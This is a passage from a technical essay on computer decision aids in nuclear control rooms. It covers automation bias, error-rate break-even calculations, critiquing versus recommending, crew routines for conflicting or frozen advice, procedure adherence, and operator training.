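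Bainbridge concludes that people are impressive problem solvers when they are not hurried and less effective when they are. This is a general judgement, and neither Skitka nor Layton and colleagues varied the time available to see its effect on checking. The pilots had no deadline comparable to the one for the coolant pumps, and four of ten still accepted the poor route. Operators cannot complete a check that takes longer than the time they have, but whether they also stop checking when they still have time is an open question. A trial could answer it by giving crews the same wrong advice with two minutes to act and with twenty.

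Beare and colleagues tested a draft American standard that allowed operators more time before their first action in more severe accidents, partly so they could recover from the initial stress. The operators generally responded within the times allowed, but their speed had no systematic relation to the accident's severity. This is mild evidence that severity alone does not slow a trained crew, although a simulator cannot reproduce the fear of a real accident.

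The draft also allowed at least 45 seconds for each separate manipulation. By that standard, stopping the three coolant pumps of a three-loop plant one at a time would take 135 seconds, more than the two minutes available. Operators can throw three switches much faster, but the comparison shows how little time a cautious designer would leave for questioning the advice.

### Whether explanations help

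The best remedy depends on why people follow bad advice. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, contrast the view that people use the computer's answer as a mental shortcut with the view that they trust it too much. If operators are taking a shortcut, the screen should make contrary evidence hard to miss. If they trust the program too much, they need accurate information about how often it is wrong.

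In one of Skitka's experiments, 61 students imagined that they were shift supervisors at a nuclear plant. The computer and the gauges disagreed about whether the reactor was overheating, and the students had to decide whether to shut it down. They knew what each source indicated and how reliable it was, so they didn't need to search for evidence. They showed no general preference for the computer and gave more weight to the more reliable source. This favours the explanation that people rely on the computer as a shortcut to avoid searching for evidence, because the bias towards it disappeared when the students no longer had to look for the conflicting reading.

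The students still showed a different bias, which favored shutdown. About two-thirds of their choices followed whichever source called for it, and the preference was stronger when doing nothing could endanger the public. During a leak, this bias could make operators more likely to follow wrong advice to reduce injection, because leaving the pumps running feels like doing nothing. A screen could counter the bias by presenting "keep injection running" as a decision and giving the reasons for it. Because the students were only reading a scenario, operating crews would have to test the idea.

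Showing people more evidence does not always stop them from following a poor recommendation. All ten of Layton's pilots who received the automatic suggestion on the San Antonio flight looked at the weather radar, but four accepted the poor route anyway. The information was on the map, but they had to work out for themselves that the forecast might be wrong. Skitka's students, by contrast, were told outright that the gauges contradicted the computer. An explanation is therefore more likely to help if it states the conflict, such as "a third gauge puts the margin at 45°F, and the pumps should then keep running", than if it lists every reading the program used.

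Alberdi and colleagues (2009) argue that people who see the problem as overreliance tend to respond with training or new procedures, which do not address all of its causes. For example, an operator who does not trust the aid too much may still miss an event because the display draws attention elsewhere.

### How often can the aid be wrong?

Whether an imperfect aid is worth having depends on how much it helps when it is right and how much it harms when it is wrong. Take an invented decision that crews get wrong 10% of the time on their own. With correct advice they get it wrong 3% of the time, and with wrong advice 80%. If the aid is wrong in a fraction *q* of accidents, the overall error rate is

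0.03 × (1 − q) + 0.80 × q = 0.03 + 0.77q

For an aid that is wrong 2% of the time, this gives about 4.5%, less than half the crew's own error rate. More than a third of the remaining errors come from the few accidents in which the advice was wrong. The benefit disappears when

0.03 + 0.77q = 0.10, so q ≈ 0.09

An aid that is wrong in more than about 9% of accidents therefore does more harm than good. The table changes one assumption at a time.

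| Assumption | Errors without the aid | Errors with an aid that is wrong 2% of the time | Break-even rate of wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 10% | 4.5% | 9% |
| Wrong advice causes errors 40% of the time | 10% | 3.7% | 19% |
| Correct advice reduces errors only to 6% | 10% | 7.5% | 5% |
| Crews alone err 5% of the time | 5% | 4.5% | 2.6% |
| An error caused by wrong advice does three times the harm | 10% | Equivalent to 7.7% | 3% |

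The crew's error rate matters most. If the crew is wrong 5% of the time, an aid that is wrong 2% of the time is hardly worth installing, and a slightly worse one would do harm. A plant with well-trained crews and good displays needs a much more reliable aid than a plant without them. The harm from each kind of error also matters a great deal, because following bad advice to cut injection could be far worse than starting a cooldown a few minutes late.

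Crews can also err when the aid gives no advice. If the aid is right in 95% of accidents, wrong in 2% and gives no advice in 3%, and crews err 40% of the time without advice, the overall error rate rises to 5.7%.

The calculation also assumes that crews alone would do no worse in the accidents that defeat the aid than in other accidents. If a bad sensor would have misled the crew anyway, the aid adds less harm than calculated. But the crew and the aid then cannot correct each other in the accidents where correction matters most.

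Skitka's data allow a rough check against real behaviour. On the 88 events that the monitor handled correctly, students made errors on 5.6% with its help and 18.4% without it. On the 12 events that it misreported or failed to announce, they made errors on 53% with the monitor and 1.4% without it. Overall, students responded correctly to an average of 88.7 of the 100 events with the monitor and 83.7 without it. By the same method as above, this advantage would disappear if the monitor failed on about 20% of events.

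So the monitor was a net benefit even though it failed on 12% of events, which is not apparent from the alarming figures for commission errors alone. The 20% figure cannot be applied to a control room, because the students without a monitor made many errors on ordinary events, which left a lot of room for improvement. The calculation also holds people's behaviour fixed, but they would probably follow a monitor less if it failed more often.

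### Recommending an action or critiquing a plan

A program can wait for the crew to form its own plan and then point out problems with that plan, instead of recommending an action first. Many early expert systems instead had the user gather data for the machine, which then produced the solution. Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987), in *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine*, studied technicians who used an expert system for troubleshooting, a task in which this division of work matters just as it does in a control room.

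Critiquing should limit the damage from wrong advice, because a crew that has already thought about the problem has a reason to resist. Suppose a critic leads crews to correct 70% of their own mistakes when it is right, so their errors fall from 10% to 3% as before. When it is wrong, assume that it fails to catch the 10% of plans that were already mistaken and talks crews out of 30% of the good ones. The error rate is then

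0.10 + 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.37

instead of 80%. With a critic that is wrong 2% of the time, the overall error rate is 3.7%, and the break-even point moves from 9% to about 21%. Nearly all of the improvement comes from the assumption that crews will defend a good plan 70% of the time. If they gave way as readily as they follow recommendations, critiquing would have no advantage.

The simplest version of Layton's route-planning tool comes closest to testing a system that criticizes the user's own plan, although it only calculated the consequences of a route. One of the ten pilots who sketched their own routes chose the dangerous one, compared with four of the ten who received a suggestion. On another flight, most of the pilots who sketched their own routes stayed farther from a storm than the computer's route did, because drawing each leg made them consider whether the forecast might be wrong.

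Planning independently also led some pilots to choose worse routes. On a third flight, four of the ten chose a southern route that took about eight minutes longer and used 3% more fuel, and three of the ten never looked at the wind map. On the San Antonio flight, one pilot's wide detour around the storms used 24% more fuel than necessary. A critic could have warned them about the winds, but a program that only calculates the result of a plan doesn't help a pilot who never thinks of a better one.

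*Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* describes the same experiment with 27 airline dispatchers. *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* draws on both groups and concludes that the computer's role can strongly affect whether a person in the loop works as a safeguard. Having a human make the final decision therefore does not fully protect against bad advice, since the program may already have shaped that decision.

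In a small LOCA, whether the program recommends an action or critiques the crew's plan should depend on the time available. The crew in the worked accident had time to choose a cooldown rate. If the supervisor entered 50°F an hour, the program could show that the water reserve would run out at 77 minutes, 20 minutes before the accumulators could inject. The supervisor would learn what was wrong with the plan and could check the calculation. The program could also critique a plan to reduce injection, because leaving the pumps running for a few more minutes is usually safe.

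When the crew needs to stop the coolant pumps, the program should recommend it immediately and show the margin, the injection flow and any reading that contradicts them. The crew does not have time to enter a plan and wait for comments, and comments that arrived after someone had switched off the pumps would be too late. For slower decisions, the program can wait for the crew's plan, but it should make a recommendation if the crew has not formed one by a set time, because comments on a plan don't help people who have not noticed the problem.

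## Rules for the crew when advice is doubtful or missing

The plant has to decide who may reject the program's advice before the system is installed in the control room, because a crew with two minutes to stop the coolant pumps has no time to work that out. It also has to decide beforehand what the crew does when the screen freezes or the accident matches none of the program's rules.

Most of the published guidance is American. NRC's *Computer-Based Procedure Systems* (2000) covers software that displays and checks procedures, and NRC's *Managing the Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Conditions* (2025) covers failing instruments and displays. The current review guidelines from O'Hara and colleagues still cover both topics. The NRC wrote all of this for design reviewers, so it contains no minute-by-minute routine for a crew. In the routines below, "synthesis" marks a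 step that no published guideline sets out, and that instead combines the guidance with evidence on how crews behave.

### Who decides, and what they check first

The NRC wants the crew to be the final authority. Operators control the order and pace of the steps, can see how the program reached a result, and can override any part of it. They may need to do so because they have information the program lacks, the advice is too strict for the situation, or the program is using outdated information.

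The plant's management decides who has authority within the crew. Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994), in *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, recorded how crews at two American plants exercised it in 38 simulator cases. When a crew doubted a procedure step, the supervisor generally asked everyone's opinion and got the shift supervisor's approval before departing from the step.

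The imaginary PWR could use a similar arrangement (synthesis). The control-room supervisor would read the advice aloud, the operators at the panels would check it, and the shift manager would approve any departure from the written procedure. The supervisor could reject the program's advice and follow the procedure without the shift manager's approval.

The shift technical advisor should watch the safety functions on the conventional panels and stay away from the program's screen (synthesis). The plant must assign this job explicitly. Massaiu (2016) reports in *Operators' Autonomous Decisions During Emergencies* that these advisors often help the crew comply with procedures, although the post was meant to provide an independent view.

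Before an action that is hard to undo, someone should check readings the program did not use. The 2025 NRC guidance distinguishes between readings that come straight from a sensor and those a computer calculates. The subcooling margin is calculated, so a second margin display fed by the same pressure gauge is not an independent check. The table is a synthesis, and a plant's analysts would have to confirm each entry.

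| Action | Check first | If there is no time to finish |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the coolant pumps | Another pressure gauge, the core exit temperature and injection flow | Stop them if injection is flowing |
| Reduce injection | Pressure trend and margin from other gauges, as well as pressurizer level | Keep injecting |
| Switch to recirculated water | Storage tank level and containment water level | Follow the written transfer steps without delay |

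The first default, stopping the pumps, is debatable because it also does harm in the wrong type of accident. The crew can close a block valve without first confirming the type of accident, because they can open it again.

### When the advice conflicts with the instruments

1. Whoever sees the conflict says so aloud, and the supervisor holds any action in the table (synthesis).
2. The supervisor opens the individual sensor readings behind the advice and sees which ones the program has marked as invalid or unvalidated. "Unvalidated" means that the program had no way to check the reading.
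3. An operator reads an instrument that measures a different physical quantity (synthesis).
4. The supervisor accepts or overrides the advice. If time runs out, the crew uses the default in the table (synthesis).
5. The system logs the disagreement automatically, and the crew adds its reason later. The reason is a synthesis, while the automatic log is an EPRI proposal that NRC includes in its guidance.

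In the earlier example of a broken steam generator tube with a false containment pressure reading, the readings page would show the supervisor that the advice to stop the coolant pumps depends on that one reading. Radiation and sump level in the containment are normal, so the supervisor would override the advice and leave the pumps running.

The program may also be right when the panel instruments are wrong. Designers should ask whether a crew could mistake a failed instrument for a fault in the plant. The 2025 NRC guidance suggests that the opposite mistake may matter more, because a crew that dismisses a real leak as a bad gauge will do nothing about it.

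### When the system goes silent or freezes

A screen without advice may mean that no rule applies or that the program has stopped. The NRC recommends a visible sign that the display is working, such as a running clock, and a way for operators to request a status check. Partial failure is harder to recognize than total failure, because the clock may keep running after a data link has failed and half the readings have stopped changing.

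1. An operator looks at the clock, requests a status check and compares one changing reading with the panel. The comparison is a synthesis.
2. If any of these fails, the supervisor declares the system lost and switches off its screen, so that nobody acts on old advice (synthesis).
3. The shift technical advisor reports the state of the safety functions from the panels. According to the 2000 guidance, this is the information operators most need when they lose a computerized procedure.
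4. The supervisor opens the paper procedure at the last confirmed step and rechecks the conditions that apply throughout, such as the criterion for stopping the coolant pumps (synthesis).
5. The crew stays on paper until the system is working again and the supervisor has compared its place in the procedure with the crew's (synthesis).

To find the right page, the crew needs a record kept outside the computer. The supervisor could write the step number and time on a card at each change of procedure (synthesis). The paper and screen versions should also be similar, as NRC recommends, so that the crew doesn't have to learn a new layout during an accident. Backups for other failed displays and instruments have received less attention, and the 2025 guidance calls their treatment piecemeal.

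If the system is working but gives no advice, the crew continues with the procedure and its own checks. The crew should not take the lack of advice as evidence that the plant is safe.

### When the accident fits no rule

1. The supervisor names the readings that the current explanation leaves out (synthesis).
2. The crew protects the safety functions with its symptom-based procedures.
3. Part of the crew continues the procedure while the rest looks for the cause, and both groups tell the supervisor before they act (synthesis).
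4. Anyone who proposes an action outside the procedure states the expected result and the sign that would make the crew reverse it. The shift manager then decides (synthesis).

The evidence for dividing the crew comes from simulated leaks from the primary circuit into a low-pressure cooling system outside the containment. In six crews, one group followed the procedures while another looked for the leak. Roth and colleagues found that these crews reached the cooldown procedure in 33 minutes on average, compared with 52 for the ten crews that alternated between the two tasks. The crews chose their own way of working, so better crews may have been more likely to divide. Dividing the work also creates a risk that one group will interfere with the other. In one case, the group looking for the leak shut off cooling water that the other group's procedure assumed was available. The groups caught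 the problem because they were telling each other what they did.

### How strictly should crews follow procedures?

This last routine relies on crews thinking for themselves, and specialists disagree about how much they should. Massaiu, building on Roth and colleagues, describes three positions. The first is that procedures should cover every contingency, so any need to improvise calls for a better procedure. The second is that procedures have gaps but following them will still prevent core damage, so crews that improvise need retraining. The third is that procedures work only if operators understand their purpose and adapt them, so training should improve operators' judgement.

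There is a good case for limiting the crew's initiative. In each of the accidents that Roth and colleagues simulated, about one crew in ten misunderstood what was happening, but the procedures would still have led those crews to actions that protected the core. Two crews that had lost and then recovered feedwater also had a leaking relief valve. At first they blamed its effects on the cooldown under way and decided against starting safety injection, which was a milder version of the mistake at Three Mile Island.

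Crews also tend to improvise when they understand the plant least. *Crew Situation Awareness, Diagnoses, and Performance in Simulated Nuclear Power Plant Process Disturbances* (1998) reports that eight crews at Halden understood the situation significantly less well in accidents that required reasoning from knowledge than in those they could handle by following rules.

Procedures do have gaps, and waiting can do harm. In the accident with recovered feedwater, the procedure contained steps that would have cut off the feedwater again, and most crews rightly skipped them. In one of the leaks outside the containment, a suitable procedure existed, but several crews could not reach it by following the prescribed transitions. Following every step by rote would have prevented severe core damage, but only after a large loss of coolant.

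A similar gap appeared at the Palo Verde plant in Arizona in March 1993. A steam generator tube broke, but the radiation monitors were not in alarm either time the crew reached the step for checking them. The crew's training had discouraged repeating such steps. The operators eventually recognized the broken tube themselves and found suitable guidance another way.

Halden researchers based a test on this event, and 9 of 14 Swedish crews departed from the prescribed procedure. In this and another difficult accident in the same study, crews that took the initiative mostly succeeded, while those that followed the text word for word usually ran out of time.

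Some specialists attribute this to Swedish working habits, so Massaiu also reviews a Halden study of five crews from three American plants. After a total loss of feedwater, the two crews that followed procedures most strictly relied on high-pressure injection for cooling for 137 and 118 minutes, compared with 57 to 96 minutes for the others. Both also cooled the reactor vessel too fast. But the researchers had designed the accidents so that following procedures literally would fail at critical points, so the results are poor evidence of how often it fails in real accidents. Weaker crews also tend to follow procedures mechanically when overwhelmed, so strictness may be partly a result of their difficulties.

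Another study counted every deliberate action six Swedish crews took that the current step did not call for. About 60% of these actions helped the plant. Crews that improvised more did no better or worse overall, but better crews were more successful when they improvised. The poor decisions came from limited engineering knowledge and unfamiliarity with how the plant responds.

A 60% success rate justifies allowing some initiative, but not unlimited initiative. The limits should depend on how much harm a mistake could do (synthesis). A supervisor could be free to test a valve that the crew can reopen, start injection early, or send someone to inspect a pipe. The supervisor would need an independent reading and the shift manager's approval to withhold or reduce cooling that the procedure calls for. This rule does not fit every decision, because stopping the coolant pumps can protect the core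 and too much cooling can damage the vessel.

A program that tracks the written procedure cannot settle such a dispute, because it will side with the procedure either way.

### Training for bad advice

Crews should practise with partial and complete failures of the system, learn when to override it, and move to paper and back, according to NRC. The guidance cites research in which operators were reluctant to override a computerized procedure and could believe it even when it was wrong. Four simulator sessions could cover the main cases (synthesis):

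| Problem | What happens | What a good crew does |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice | Two pressure gauges read high and the program advises reducing injection | Finds the third gauge and keeps injecting |
| Wrong panel | A relief valve is open but the panel shows it closed, and the program advises closing the block valve | Closes it |
| Frozen screen | Readings stop changing ten minutes into a small LOCA | Notices quickly and finds its place on paper |
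| No matching rule | A leak starts while the plant is shut down and partly cooled | Protects the safety functions and looks for the cause |

The second session is included because crews that met only wrong advice would learn to reject all advice. Instructors should count how often crews reject good advice as well as how often they accept bad advice, and most sessions should include only good advice (synthesis). Some sessions should also run for several hours. Massaiu suggests that training concentrates on roughly the first hour of an accident, when procedures are most detailed, while crews need more judgement later.

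A plant can introduce the system through training. At Kuosheng, instructors first used EOPTS to follow the crews' actions. Crews then used it to study accident strategies and finally to respond to simulated accidents. The trial exposed several errors in the paper procedures.

AI may make such sessions easier to prepare. Halldale reported in October 2026 that GSE Solutions will add Nuclearn's AI to its training simulators. Instructors will be able to describe a scenario in ordinary language, and the software will summarize a crew's performance, adapt quizzes to each trainee and explain the plant's physics. An instructor could quickly create a dozen small LOCAs with different false readings. But a whole crew could learn a bad rule from a wrong explanation, as crews did from training about the pressurizer before 1979, so an engineer should check the explanations first.

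Nuclearn also plans to use simulator data to build decision support for operators. If one company's AI both advises crews and writes their tests, the tests may leave out the accidents the adviser handles badly. People who did not build the adviser should choose some of the scenarios (synthesis).

### Keeping the rules up to date

If the plant installs more accurate pressure gauges, the 17°F margin limit used in R8, R9 and R10 will change, because it consists entirely of instrument error. NRC says the plant must be able to trace a changed value to every step in which it appears. Engineers should then repeat the conflict checks and regression scenarios, and correct the paper backup the same day (synthesis). Otherwise a crew that loses the screen will find a different limit on paper. Temporary changes also need a clear mark on the screen.

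According to the introduction to IEC 62646, excerpted by GlobalSpec, computerized procedures have an advantage over paper provided they are kept up to date. In 2026, Idaho National Laboratory described a project to connect the writing of digital procedures for a reactor test site with its document approval system. This connection should make the procedures on screen less likely to differ from the approved text.

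Engineers can use the log of disagreements to find rules that need attention. Since emergencies are rare, most entries will come from the simulator. For each entry, engineers should determine whether the cause was a bad rule, a false reading, an outdated limit or a mistake by the crew (synthesis). They also need to review advice that crews accepted, because the log won't include cases where a crew followed wrong advice.

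Managers should not use the log to discipline operators, because operators could avoid appearing in it by accepting whatever the program recommends. If crews repeatedly reject a rule for good reason, the plant should withdraw it until engineers have repaired and retested it, and the screen should show that the rule is missing (synthesis).
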